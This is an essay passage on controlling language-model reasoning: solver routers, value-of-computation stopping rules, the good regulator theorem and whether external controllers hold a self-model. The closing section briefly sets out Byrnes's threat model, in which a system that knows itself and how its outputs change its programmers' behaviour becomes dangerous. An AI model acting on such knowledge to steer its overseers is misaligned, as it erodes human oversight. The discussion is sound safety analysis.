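The 2007 version won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze at that year's SAT Competition, which drew more than 30 solvers. Independent organisers ran the contest, so Xu and colleagues had no control over the test problems.

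In *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT*, Nikolić (2011) called SATzilla a "rather complex machinery" and built a selector based on k-nearest neighbours (kNN), presenting it as simpler and more efficient. For a new formula, the selector finds the most similar formulas in the training set and chooses a solver based on how each solver performed on them.

### Running several solvers at once

A system that runs several solvers in parallel has less need to predict which one will succeed. Huberman, Lukose and Hogg introduced the term "algorithm portfolio" for this strategy in 1997, and later authors extended the term to selectors such as SATzilla.

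Suppose one solver needs 10 seconds for a first formula and 10,000 for a second, and another solver needs the reverse. Either solver alone takes 10,010 seconds for both formulas. If they run as a portfolio, sharing one processor equally, each runs at half speed and one of them solves each formula in 20 seconds, so the two formulas take 40 seconds. A perfect selector would take 20. The portfolio gets most of the benefit without prediction, though its overhead grows with the number of solvers.

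This works for SAT because a solver that finishes has normally settled the question, whereas a language model can finish with a wrong answer. If A and B both attempt all 1,000 problems, the system still has to choose which answer to release when theirs differ. A portfolio of language models therefore needs a verifier in place of the router's prediction of which model will succeed.

With a perfect verifier, the system can run A on every problem and B only on the 380 that A gets wrong. If the solvers succeed independently within each class, this produces 800 right answers from 1,380 runs, compared with 720 from 1,000 runs for the perfect router. With the imperfect verifier from the last section, which passes 10% of wrong answers, the system releases 782 right answers and 56 wrong ones.

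### FrugalGPT and RouteLLM

Early systems for language models mostly chose between a cheap model and an expensive one. FrugalGPT used the arrangement just described, called a cascade. A cheap model answers, a trained scorer rates the answer, and the system calls a more expensive model if the rating is too low. The scorer serves as a confidence wrapper, so the cheap model doesn't have to judge itself. RouteLLM chooses a model before either has answered. It is trained on data about which of two models' answers people preferred. For each new question, it predicts how likely people are to prefer the strong model's answer, and uses that model if the prediction passes a threshold.

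Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested both in *LLMRouterBench*. The strong model was GPT-5, and the cheap one was Qwen3-235B, which costs about a twentieth as much. The test covered ten sets of questions and tasks, including contest mathematics, programming and factual recall.

| System | Average accuracy | Cost relative to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B alone | 55.7% | 6% |
| FrugalGPT | 59.7% | 47% |
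| GPT-5 alone | 66.0% | 100% |
| RouteLLM | 67.7% | 89% |

RouteLLM was both more accurate and cheaper than GPT-5 alone. Nearly all its gain came from two of the ten collections, one of short factual questions and one of open-ended requests, and on the other eight it stayed within 0.6 points of GPT-5. Qwen3-235B beat GPT-5 on average on both of those collections, which means that much of RouteLLM's task was to learn which kinds of question suit the cheap model. FrugalGPT was cheaper but lost more than six points. Li and colleagues ran it with a default threshold and at most two models per question, so other settings might have worked better.

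### How often routers beat simple baselines

Li and colleagues tested routers on two pools of models. One contained 20 small models of similar size, where the only aim was accuracy. The other contained 13 flagship models from 2025 with very different prices.

| Method | Average accuracy, 20 small models | Average accuracy, 13 flagship models |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8% | 53.5% |
| Best single model | 68.0% (Qwen3-8B) | 66.0% (GPT-5) |
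| Best router | 71.9% | 68.6% |
| Best model for each collection | 73.1% | 69.2% |
| Oracle | 91.6% | 85.7% |

Four of the five routers beat the best single model in the small pool, and three of six did in the flagship pool. The best router closed 17% of the gap to the oracle among the small models and 13% among the flagships. The worst result came from the automatic router of OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many providers' models. It averaged 49.7% on the nine collections it could attempt, while GPT-5, one of the models it could choose, averaged 65.6% on the same collections.

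The best router in both pools, Avengers, requires no neural-network training. It converts each training question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sorts the questions into 64 clusters. A new question goes to whichever model did best on the nearest cluster. For the flagship pool, the method also weighs cost against accuracy, and at its cheaper settings it matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. That saving seems to me a better practical argument for routing than the 2.6-point gain.

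In both pools, the best router scored within about a point of always using the best model for each collection. Li and colleagues infer that routers may gain mostly by distinguishing broad domains, such as mathematics and code. On the questions that at most three of the 20 small models got right, Avengers chose a model with the right answer only 24.6% of the time.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, ran a larger comparison of 21 routers on five benchmarks. Their simple baseline was kNN, the method Nikolić used for SAT, and they did not report the best single model. Only one router had a higher average accuracy than kNN, by 0.06 points. The best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle.

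Luck can inflate an oracle's accuracy. If a model has a one-in-five chance on a question and happens to get it right, the oracle is scored as correct for choosing that model, though no router could have foreseen the success. Lu and colleagues checked this on their benchmark by having each model answer ten times and counting the majority result. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so luck explains little of that gap.

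They trace the gap to hard questions, meaning those that only a few of the available models get right. These made up between 8.5% and 43.2% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap. The routers they examined chose much the same models for hard questions as for all questions, usually the model with the best overall record, although the right answers to hard questions were spread more evenly across the models. Two leading routers could disagree on as many as 70% of questions and still have nearly equal accuracy, because their extra successes roughly cancelled out.

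Expanding the training set from about 23,000 to 302,000 questions, with a larger text encoder and full fine-tuning, raised the average accuracy of eight routers by only 1.24 points. They remained 13.27 points below the oracle. A kNN router with the same data and encoder but no fine-tuning matched their average.

Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers part of a model's attempt, since the attempt may reveal difficulties that the question doesn't. This fits the probe experiments by Ashuach and colleagues, in which a model's own activations gave little advantage in predicting its success before it started work. A router that reads partial attempts would have more information, but generating those attempts would take extra compute, much as it does in a cascade.

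Small gains also deserve caution because anyone who tries many routers and reports the best will tend to pick one that was partly lucky on the test questions. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) examines how much gain, and how much remaining gap, researchers can still certify after trying many models and routers.

### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI brought model routing to a very large public in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users saw one model, but a router chose between faster models and slower ones that reason at length before answering. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the router based its choice on the type and complexity of the request, the tools needed and any explicit instruction, such as "think hard", and it learned from users' behaviour. By deciding whether the system would reason at length, the router also did part of a controller's job.

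After GPT-5 launched with a model router, users complained about lost control, degraded performance and the disappearance of older models they had grown attached to (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, said it had fixed buggy routing, and added manual settings called Auto, Fast and Thinking (The Decoder, *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*). Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routers, suspected that the system sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, whose answers then contradicted each other, but he couldn't confirm it.

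In December 2025, OpenAI withdrew the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) dates the release note to December 11. These users got the fast model by default but could still select the reasoning model by hand. OpenAI's stated reason, according to a copy of the note on Devicebase, was "to maximize choice". Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router.

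Wired reported other reasons for the rollback, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. A source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Cost may also have been a factor. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said soon after the launch that the router raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers who did from 7% to 24%. OpenAI told Wired that free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience, and that it might bring the router back for free users once the technology improved.

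The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence about whether routers can predict which model will succeed. Even a router that sent every difficult question to the right model would do badly on waiting time, user numbers and cost, because those answers are slow and expensive. The case does show that a company may not want the most accurate choice. OpenAI has also said it hopes to merge its models into one, which would move the choice of effort back into the solver.

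### The router's record of its solvers

Lu and colleagues describe most routers as a predictor followed by a selector. For question q and model m, the predictor estimates p, the chance that m will answer q correctly. The selector then picks the model with the highest value of

(1 − λ) × p − λ × cost

where λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of success at a cost of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and another has an 80% chance at a cost of 0.1. With λ = 0, the selector takes the first. With λ = 0.3, the scores are 0.48 and 0.53, so it takes the second.

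The predictor is an explicit model of the solvers' abilities, and the solvers have no access to it. SATzilla stores it as a set of weights for each solver. A kNN router stores past questions and whether each model succeeded on them, and the benchmark by Lu and colleagues contains 2.8 million such results for nine models. For solvers A and B, the predictor needs only four percentages. Whether this model of the solvers counts as the system's self-model depends on whether the system includes the router.

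Because the record is separate, engineers can replace a solver without retraining the others, though they must measure the new one first. A router also easily passes the earlier tests for separation, because it can have its own weights and work with frozen solvers, and the chosen solver receives only the question.

The router's choices change which problems each solver gets, and this affects the confidence wrapper. On all 1,000 problems, A is right 62% of the time and B 54%. Behind the router that misclassifies 20% of each class, A answers 560 problems and gets 80% of them right, while B answers 440 and gets 49% right. A wrapper that stores only each solver's overall accuracy would be underconfident about A and overconfident about B, so engineers have to refit it on the problems the router sends to each solver. If they also fine-tuned B on the problems it receives, B's weights would reflect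 the router's predictions of what B is good at, even if nobody gave B any information about the router.

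## The value of a computation, and who can estimate it

Every controller judges whether more work on a problem is worth the tokens. MetaCtrl and Meta's four-stage controller do so without calculating the expected gain. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out a way to calculate that gain in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), an approach now called rational metareasoning. It treats a computation as an action that changes only the agent's beliefs, so the computation's value comes entirely from the better choice it may lead to.

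People seem to be good at choosing which computations to make. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning to select computations* that Deep Blue evaluated 200 million chess positions a second to beat Garry Kasparov, who played almost as well while evaluating about three a second.

### Pricing a computation

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write the value of computation, or VOC, in a form equivalent to this:

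VOC(c, b) = E[ max_a E[U(a) | b′] ] − max_a E[U(a) | b] − cost(c)

Here b is the belief state, the agent's current beliefs about how good its options are, and c is a computation it could run, which would change the belief state to b′. U(a) is the worth of an action a, such as releasing a particular answer, and E[U(a) | b] is its expected worth given b. max_a selects the best action. The outer E averages over the belief states that c might produce, because the agent can't foresee the result of a computation. The cost is in the same units as the worth. The agent should run the computation with the highest VOC, or stop and act if no computation has a positive VOC.

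Suppose a right answer is worth 40 units, and the solver has two candidate answers with a 60% and a 40% chance of being right. Releasing the better one is worth 24 units on average. A check that settles which answer is right raises that to 40, and deducting 3 units for running the check leaves a VOC of 13. A weaker check, with the same deduction, would move the better answer's chance to either 55% or 65%, with equal probability. The controller would release the same answer in both cases, so this check's VOC is −3. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of a chapter by Russell and Wefald, lists both reasons for not computing, that the time used outweighs the gain and that the result can't make a difference.

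In the thousand-problem example, let 1,000 tokens cost 1 unit. Increasing the tokens for a hard problem from 1,000 to 8,000 costs 7 more units and raises the chance of a right answer from 20% to 50%. This is worthwhile if a right answer is worth more than 7 / 0.30, or about 23 units. If a right answer is worth 40 units, the VOC is 0.30 × 40 − 7 = 5. For an easy problem, the same increase leaves the chance at 90%, so the VOC is −7.

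The result also depends on what the gate and the verifier do with the answer. Suppose a wrong answer loses 40 units and a gate can withhold it. At 1,000 tokens the gate withholds answers to hard problems, since releasing one would lose 24 units on average. At 8,000 tokens, releasing one gains nothing on average, the same as withholding it. The extra 7,000 tokens raise accuracy by 30 percentage points but have a VOC of −7. With a perfect verifier, the VOC is 5 again. A controller that ignores the components after the solver will therefore misjudge the value of the solver's work.

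### The one-step error

Evaluating every possible sequence of computations itself takes a lot of computation. A common shortcut, which Russell and Wefald also used, is to value each computation as if it were the last before acting. The formula above does this when c is a single step, because it compares acting now with acting immediately after c.

The table shows the one-step rule applied to two kinds of hard problem. In both, the chance of a right answer rises from 20% to 50% over 7,000 tokens, and a right answer is worth 40 units. Most of that rise comes early for one kind, and all of it comes in the last 1,000 tokens for the other.

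| Tokens so far | Early gain: chance of being right | Early gain: VOC of the next 1,000 tokens | Late gain: chance of being right | Late gain: VOC of the next 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 3.8 | 20% | −1 |
| 2,000 | 32% | 2.2 | 20% | −1 |
| 3,000 | 40% | 1.0 | 20% | −1 |
| 4,000 | 45% | 0.2 | 20% | −1 |
| 5,000 | 48% | −0.6 | 20% | −1 |
| 6,000 | 49% | −0.6 | 20% | −1 |
| 7,000 | 50% | −1.0 | 20% | 11 |
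| 8,000 | 50% | – | 50% | – |

On the early-gain problem, the rule stops at 5,000 tokens, for a net gain of 7.2 units, and no other stopping point does better. On the late-gain problem, it stops at 1,000 tokens and misses the 5 units that a full run would have gained. It never reaches the step from 7,000 to 8,000 tokens, which is worth 11 units.

As Callaway and colleagues explain, the one-step rule is optimal when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. Their example of the opposite case is an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. She can simulate the damage, but failing to evacuate a city that is then hit is so harmful that one reassuring simulation may not justify leaving people there, though two or more might. A one-step rule therefore assigns the first simulation no value, and a manager who follows the rule never runs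 it.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) proved in *Selecting Computations* that the one-step rule may stop too early but never continues when the best possible policy would stop. They also simulated a choice among 25 options with unknown success rates. As they reduced the penalty for each computation, the one-step rule's results soon stopped improving, because it reached a point where no single computation could change its choice.

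Reasoning tasks often resemble the late-gain column. An unfinished proof may have no value until its final lemma is proved, and a program may fail every test until its last function works. Stopping rules based on agreement between successive answers, such as Dynasor's, have a similar weakness. On a late-gain problem, the answers at 2,000 and 3,000 tokens may agree because the solver is stuck on the same wrong answer.

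### Thinking as a sequence of decisions

A controller has to plan the whole run to avoid the one-step error. Hay and colleagues formulated this as a Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions made in sequence under uncertainty. The state is the list of results from all computations so far, which determines the agent's beliefs. In each state, the agent either runs another computation and incurs a penalty, or stops and receives the expected value of its best action. A solution is a policy, which specifies what to do in every state the agent could reach.

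A policy can be worth much more than a fixed run length because it can respond to what happens during the run. Suppose a sign at 2,000 tokens shows whether a hard problem is among the 30% that only a longer run would solve. Reaching the sign costs 1 unit. The controller then spends 6 more units only on those 30%, so the VOC is 0.30 × (40 − 6) − 1 = 9.2, compared with 5 for running every hard problem to the end. To break even, a right answer has to be worth only about 9 units instead of about 23. A perfect sign is unrealistic, but the example shows how much of the value comes from being able to abandon a run.

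Hay and colleagues proved that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. For a hard problem after 1,000 tokens, learning the right answer for certain would raise the expected worth from 8 to 40 units. Each step costs 1 unit, so the best policy would use at most 32 further steps, or 32,000 tokens, on average.

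In an individual run, however, the best policy can keep computing far longer. In their example, the agent chooses between an option that succeeds half the time and another that is equally likely to have a success rate of one third or two thirds. One simulated success and one simulated failure of the second option cancel out, returning the agent to its starting beliefs. If another simulation was worth running at the start, it is worth running again. An unlucky run can continue this way until it has used more computation than the decision is worth, because computation already used doesn't affect whether the next simulation is worthwhile. The best policy therefore need not include a hard cap on tokens, though a cap does protect a company's budget.

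For the simplest problems, a computer can find the best policy exactly. When an agent chooses between one option with a known success rate and another whose rate could be anything, the best policy never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, where c is the cost of one simulation as a share of the value of success. At c = 0.001, the limit is 247 simulations, which is few enough for a program to work through all the possible states.

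For a language model, the state would include the text so far. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts, and a reasoning run may have 8,000 tokens. According to *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning* (2024), controlling the thinking about a problem is always at least as hard as the problem itself. The paper also notes that most recent studies have relied on one-step or other approximate solutions, or kept to small sets of states.

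Approximations can still be useful. Hay and colleagues modified a program that plays Go by simulating many games from the current position. Their version used estimates of the value of information to choose which moves to simulate first, stopped when further simulation no longer seemed worthwhile, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small 9 × 9 board, it won up to 64% of its games against the standard search. They had no natural measure of how much benefit would justify a simulation, so they played calibration games to find a threshold that worked. Graves had the same difficulty with his halting networks.

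### Deciding how to decide

A controller has to compute to estimate the value of a computation, so perhaps it should first estimate whether that estimate is worth making, and so on without end. Icard (2014) recounts in *The Algorithmic Mind* that the statistician Leonard Savage raised this worry in 1954 and suspected that any formal treatment would lead to "fruitless and endless regression". Savage later gave the example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from things the person already knows, so standard decision theory requires a bet on the right digit, even if working it out would take more effort than the prize is worth.

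I. J. Good, another statistician, had proposed in 1968 that chess programs use the expected gain from a computation to control their search. He later coined the term "Type II rationality", which Hay and colleagues describe as the property of an agent that optimally solves the problem of what to compute before it acts. This definition of rationality accounts for the resources an agent uses in thinking. But as they describe it, it leaves out the resources needed to find that optimal solution, which are enormous for most problems.

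The philosopher Ian Hacking replied to Savage in 1967 that one may count the effort of as many levels of thinking as one likes, but has to disregard the effort of the last one. If a scientist takes ten minutes with a pencil to choose a method that will run for hours on a computer, the ten minutes hardly matter. Icard agrees about the scientist but objects that Hacking gives no way to tell when the top level really takes that little effort. A language model controller that reads 100 tokens to allocate 7,000 is in the scientist's position, but when Meta's four-stage controller has a small budget, control takes up too large a share of it to disregard.

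The economist Barton Lipman studied the regress itself. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates it with the decision of how much to save for retirement. The basic problem offers only amounts of money, a richer one adds ways of deciding on an amount, a still richer one adds ways of choosing among those, and so on. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991), Lipman continued this sequence beyond every finite level. He showed that, on the right interpretation, it produces a model of all the options as the agent perceives them, including every way to refine those perceptions. Within that model the agent must choose the option it perceives as best, so one can consistently model an agent with limited reasoning as choosing optimally.

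This removes the contradiction but gives a controller little guidance. Thorstad objects that each level takes much more work to solve than the one below and soon adds almost nothing, so the endless problem no longer resembles the one a limited agent faces. He also cites Philippe Mongin's result that a problem of this kind has a solution only if the agent's way of deliberating returns the same action whatever the state of the world. A controller that deliberated this way would set the same budget for every problem.

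Icard traces the paradox to three claims that cannot all be true: one can consult decision theory in any situation to decide what to do, consulting it is a form of deliberation, and the theory sometimes recommends not deliberating at all. He gives up the first. The theory remains useful for designing an agent in advance or assessing it afterwards, but at the moment of choice the agent has to rely on something simpler. Icard expects people to control their own reasoning mostly by simple heuristics.

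Engineers can do the same by doing the heavy calculations beforehand and putting a fixed or learned policy at the top that takes almost no computation to run. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) rejected perfect rationality as a foundation for AI because nobody can achieve it. It proposed judging a whole program, including any control it contains, against the other programs that the same machine could run. This standard doesn't require the program to justify its own control while it is running.

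Callaway and colleagues built a policy of this kind. They observed that the true value of a computation, before costs, lies between the value of one step and the value of perfect information, provided that more computation never makes decisions worse on average. Their method, in its simplest form, blends the two:

estimated VOC = w₁ × (value of one step) + w₂ × (value of perfect information) − w₃ × (cost of one step)

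The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, and w₃ is at least 1 because more steps may follow. The method learns the weights from practice problems, and using them afterward takes very little computation. Suppose it has learned weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 7. At the start of the late-gain problem, the estimate is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 32 − 7 × 1 = 1, so the controller continues, and it would keep going to 8,000 tokens. With the same weights, it stops at 4,000 tokens on the early-gain problem, only 0.2 units short of the best result.

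Callaway and colleagues tested the method on a yes-or-no prediction. The agent could make up to 29 observations before answering, and earned 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The learned policy was never more than 5.19% worse than the best possible one, and on average 20.3% better than the one-step rule. The problem was small enough for a computer to solve exactly, and two numbers were enough to describe the agent's beliefs. Nobody has such a compact summary of a half-finished proof, so the result shows that a policy that needs little computation can come close to the optimum, but not how to build one for a language model.

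Learning a policy still takes computation, but that computation is spread over many problems. In the thousand-problem example, sorting easy problems from hard ones saves an average of 4,200 tokens per problem compared with giving every problem 8,000. If gathering the data and training the controller took 420 million tokens, the controller would need to handle 100,000 problems to save that many. Someone still has to decide how much computation to use for training, and the regress ends when engineers simply pick a figure.

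Even a good policy will wrongly stop some runs, and Thorstad argues that we should assess the policy and its results separately. His example is a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball's price is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. It may be rational in general to accept quick answers unchecked, since checking them all would take too much effort, but that doesn't make the 10-cent answer rational.

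### What the estimator has to know

To estimate the value of another 1,000 tokens, a controller needs information about the problem, including what a right answer is worth, and about the progress so far, such as whether the solver has settled on an answer. It also needs to know how this solver's chance of success usually grows with more work, which computer scientists call a performance profile. The columns of percentages in the table are two such profiles.

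The profile can stay outside the solver, like a router's record of its solvers. Engineers can build it by running the solver on graded problems at several budgets. Decades ago, in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman used incomplete profiles of this kind to control how much effort a reasoning system put into a problem before acting, and they applied their techniques in medicine. De Sabbata and colleagues instead train the language model itself on a reward based on the value of computation, which puts the estimate inside the solver.

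An outside estimator that reads only the solver's text may well be worse than the solver at judging progress, but it isn't at a disadvantage in estimating the profile. A solver that works on one problem at a time, with no memory of earlier runs, can't observe how often it succeeds at 8,000 tokens, so it would have to get that information from its training or its prompt.

More detailed profiles can increase the net gain, but only if using them takes few enough tokens. Suppose half of the 400 hard problems are early-gain and half late-gain. A controller with only the average profile does best by running them all to 8,000 tokens, for a net gain of 5 units each. A controller that could tell the two kinds apart would stop the early-gain ones at 5,000 tokens and average 6.1 units. That adds 1.1 units per problem, so a controller that used more than 1,100 tokens of reading and thinking per problem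 to tell them apart would lose more than it gained.

Profiles go out of date when the solver changes. If a new version reaches 50% by 4,000 tokens and then stops improving, a controller still using the old late-gain profile will waste 4 units on every such problem.

A controller can also corrupt its own data. If it stops every hard problem at 1,000 tokens, later records won't show that the success rate would have been much higher at 8,000. Engineers can prevent this by letting a few randomly chosen hard problems run to 8,000 tokens. Doing this for one hard problem in 20 would mean 20 longer runs per thousand problems, which would use 140,000 extra tokens. About 10 of those runs should end in a right answer, compared with 4 at the lower budget.

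## Whether outside control removes the self-model or moves it

Controllers, wrappers and routers usually hold some record of how well the solver does, such as a table, a set of fitted weights or a performance profile. One can object that these designs never get rid of the self-model and only move it to another part of the same system. This relocation argument has four steps:

1. To control a solver well, a controller has to predict how the solver will do.
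2. Anything that can make those predictions contains a model of the solver.
3. The controller is part of the system.
4. So the system contains a model of itself.

The link between control and modelling even has a well-known theorem behind it, but the theorem proves much less than its title suggests.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

The theorem comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that designers of complex regulators have to build a model of what they regulate. They also concluded that, to regulate well and efficiently, a brain must learn by modelling its environment.

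In their setting, the state of a system S and the action of a regulator R together determine an outcome Z. The regulator is successful if the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by their entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

The entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs. Suppose the weather is cold, mild and hot a third of the time each, and a thermostat keeps the room comfortable in mild and hot weather. In cold weather, it turns on the heating only half the time. The room is then comfortable five-sixths of the time and cold the rest, so the entropy is 0.65 bits. If the thermostat always heats in cold weather, the entropy falls to zero.

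The proof generalises this example. If a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, and the two lead to different outcomes, it can lower the entropy by always choosing the action whose outcome is more common overall. The best regulators therefore never mix actions with different outcomes in the same state. They could still choose at random between actions with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby set such regulators aside as unnecessarily complex. The simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in the same state. In the theorem, "model" means only that the regulator's action is a function of the system's state.

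That function can even be constant, as *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) points out, in which case the regulator's action carries no information about the system. The same post repeats an example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F. The temperature has very low entropy, but the thermostat is useless. A controller that stopped every run at the first token would also count as a perfect regulator, because the outcome would always be failure.

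*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) added that the original proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system's state. A controller doesn't, since it may see the solver's text without knowing whether the solver is on the right track. Wentworth changed the regulator's goal from low entropy to high expected utility and gave it only partial evidence. The simplest optimal regulator then acts the same way whenever the evidence implies the same probabilities for the system's state. It behaves as if it had worked out those probabilities, but Wentworth's proof doesn't require it to compute them internally.

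To show that the regulator must contain a model, he added a memory and set four conditions. The regulator must decide optimally. Some of its information arrives early, so it must store what it will need later. Storage takes resources, so it keeps as little as possible. Later information can determine which of many decisions it faces, and these decisions vary enough that any two different sets of probabilities for the system's states would require different actions in at least one. Under these conditions, what the regulator stores must correspond exactly to the probabilities of the system's states, given the early information.

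An abstention gate's threshold, for example, depends on c, the penalty for a wrong answer. If c is always 1, the threshold is always 50%, and the gate only needs to store "release" for easy problems and "withhold" for hard ones, whether the solver gets 51% or 90% of the easy ones right. If c can take any value, the gate needs the actual percentages, because some threshold falls between any two different percentages. A gate therefore has to hold a real model of the solver's reliability if it serves users with very different stakes, but not if it has one fixed purpose.

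Both results apply only to optimal regulators, and real controllers are far from optimal. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* allows outcomes that depend partly on chance, which suits solvers better because the same solver can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

Experiments suggest that a controller can work with only a rough model of its solver. Wen and colleagues stress that a problem may be trivial for a strong solver and demanding for a weak one. Yet MetaCtrl, which reads only text, worked on solvers it had never been trained with. It probably learned mostly about reasoning text in general, such as what a finished argument looks like, rather than about any particular solver. The limits of such a general model may show in the largest solver tested, where MetaCtrl saved many tokens without raising accuracy.

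### Where the system ends

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can attribute beliefs about the environment to any good regulator, even one that is not optimal. A regulator is good in this sense if, from some starting point, it and its environment stay within a set of acceptable conditions forever. The observer treats each internal state of the regulator as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that may accompany it, and these beliefs change consistently as new information arrives.

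The theorem can cover so many cases because it allows trivial models. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can attribute only one, unchanging belief to it. The model in a stopwatch that cuts the solver off at 8,000 tokens is also simple. An observer could interpret the stopwatch as having a belief about how many tokens the solver has written, but not about whether the mathematics is going well. Engineers may have chosen 8,000 because they knew how the solver does on hard problems, but the stopwatch doesn't contain that knowledge.

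Virgo and colleagues emphasise that the observer also chooses where the regulator ends and its environment begins. Whether the observer draws the boundary around the controller alone or around the controller and solver together, the theorem does not attribute to the regulator a model of itself. If the regulator is the controller alone, the solver is part of its environment, and the theorem attributes to the controller a model of the solver. If the regulator is the controller and the solver together, the pair regulates its own running, and the theorem attributes to it a model of what lies outside it, such as the problems that arrive. Virgo and colleagues make the same point about living things, since a system that regulates itself well must have a model of its environment.

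By the definition used so far, however, a solver combined with a gate and a two-row table of the solver's success rates does have a self-model, because the combination contains and uses information about one of its parts. The solver alone still has none. The relocation argument is therefore right about the combination, but this self-model is almost harmless. Nothing in the table marks the solver as "me", and the gate would work equally well if engineers replaced the solver with another company's model that had the same success rates.

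Who updates the table also matters. If engineers revise it by hand every month, it is as much their knowledge as the system's. If a program updates it after every graded run and uses it for the next one, information about the solver is used to control the solver without passing through a person. The case for calling the table the system's own self-model is then much stronger.

### SOFAI and its "model of self"

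Some designers say they want their system to have a self-model. One example is SOFAI ("slow and fast AI"), an architecture from IBM Research and several universities. It follows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate reasoning. A fast solver answers every problem, and a metacognitive module decides whether to accept the answer or call a slow solver.

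Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, gave the architecture an explicit "model of self". It records the solvers' past decisions, the rewards they earned, the time and memory they used, the resources now available and the expected reward for a task. It also records the metacognitive module's own past use of resources, so the module can account for the effort of deciding how to decide, at least for one level of the regress.

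The module works in two stages. In the quick stage, it accepts the fast solver's answer if the solver's confidence is high enough for the expected reward, or if too little time or memory remains for a closer look. Otherwise, it uses the model of self to estimate how much better the slow solver would do, and calls the slow solver if the expected gain exceeds the expected cost. This is the one-step rule for the value of a computation.

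*Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) tested the architecture on a 9 × 9 grid. The system had to reach a goal while avoiding penalties for certain moves, squares and colours. It made 1,000 journeys on each of ten random grids. At first it mostly used the slow solver, but after about 450 journeys it used the fast one more often. The combination earned more reward and took less time than either solver alone.

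The fast solver improved because it also reads the model of self. It picks its next move from the stored rewards of past moves on the same square, including the slow solver's moves. When it ran alone, without the slow solver's experience, it did very badly. So in this design a solver shares the self-model and gets its skill from it. But the solver uses the record as a list of moves and rewards, and a list from another system on the same grid would have worked equally well, so the record is better described as a memory than as a model of self.

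A later version for language models, SOFAI-LM, relies less on prediction. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) tests it on graph colouring and on debugging programs. Its metacognitive module checks the solver's answer after each attempt. For a colouring, the check calculates the share of links whose two ends have different colours. If the answer falls short, the module sends the solver feedback on the errors. After a fixed number of tries, or if the answers stop improving, it calls a slower reasoning model.

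This module can control the solver without estimating its skill because it can reliably check the work. With up to 15 tries, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a reasoning model of the same size on both tasks. The first premise of the relocation argument, that control requires prediction, is therefore false when checking is sound and takes little compute.

But the feedback puts information about the solver into the solver's own input. One variant stores the solver's full sequence of attempts and every comment on them. Khandelwal and colleagues also set the model to give nearly the same answer to the same prompt, so it could only improve if the prompt changed. Plain restarts, which had worked as well for GPT-4 as telling it "wrong", would have achieved very little here. In this design, the solver gets a running record of its own failures, and the controller needs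 hardly any model of the solver.

### Two copies of one model

If the controller and the solver are two copies of the same network, as in Meta's four-stage controller, outside control may neither remove the self-model nor move it. If training has taught the network that models like it overrate their long proofs, both copies have this information in their weights. Engineers can give the controller a prompt that draws on it and the solver one that doesn't, but the information is still in the solver.

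If the controller and solver are copies of the same model, what the controller learns about the solver is also true of the controller. The controller may not realize this, like a doctor reading an anonymous medical file that happens to be her own. Seeing her name on the file would tell her that it was hers. Similarly, a line in the controller's prompt saying that the solver is another copy of the same model might let the controller apply the information to itself. Giving the two separate weights makes this less likely, as well as helping to avoid shared blind spots.

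### Two conditions for danger

In the comments under *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes argued that a system is dangerous only if it has two kinds of knowledge. One is knowledge of itself, such as an entry in its world model that amounts to "I wrote 0 into register X". The other is knowledge of what its outputs cause, such as programmers reading that register and changing their behaviour. A system with both can learn how its decisions affect the world and act on what it learns.

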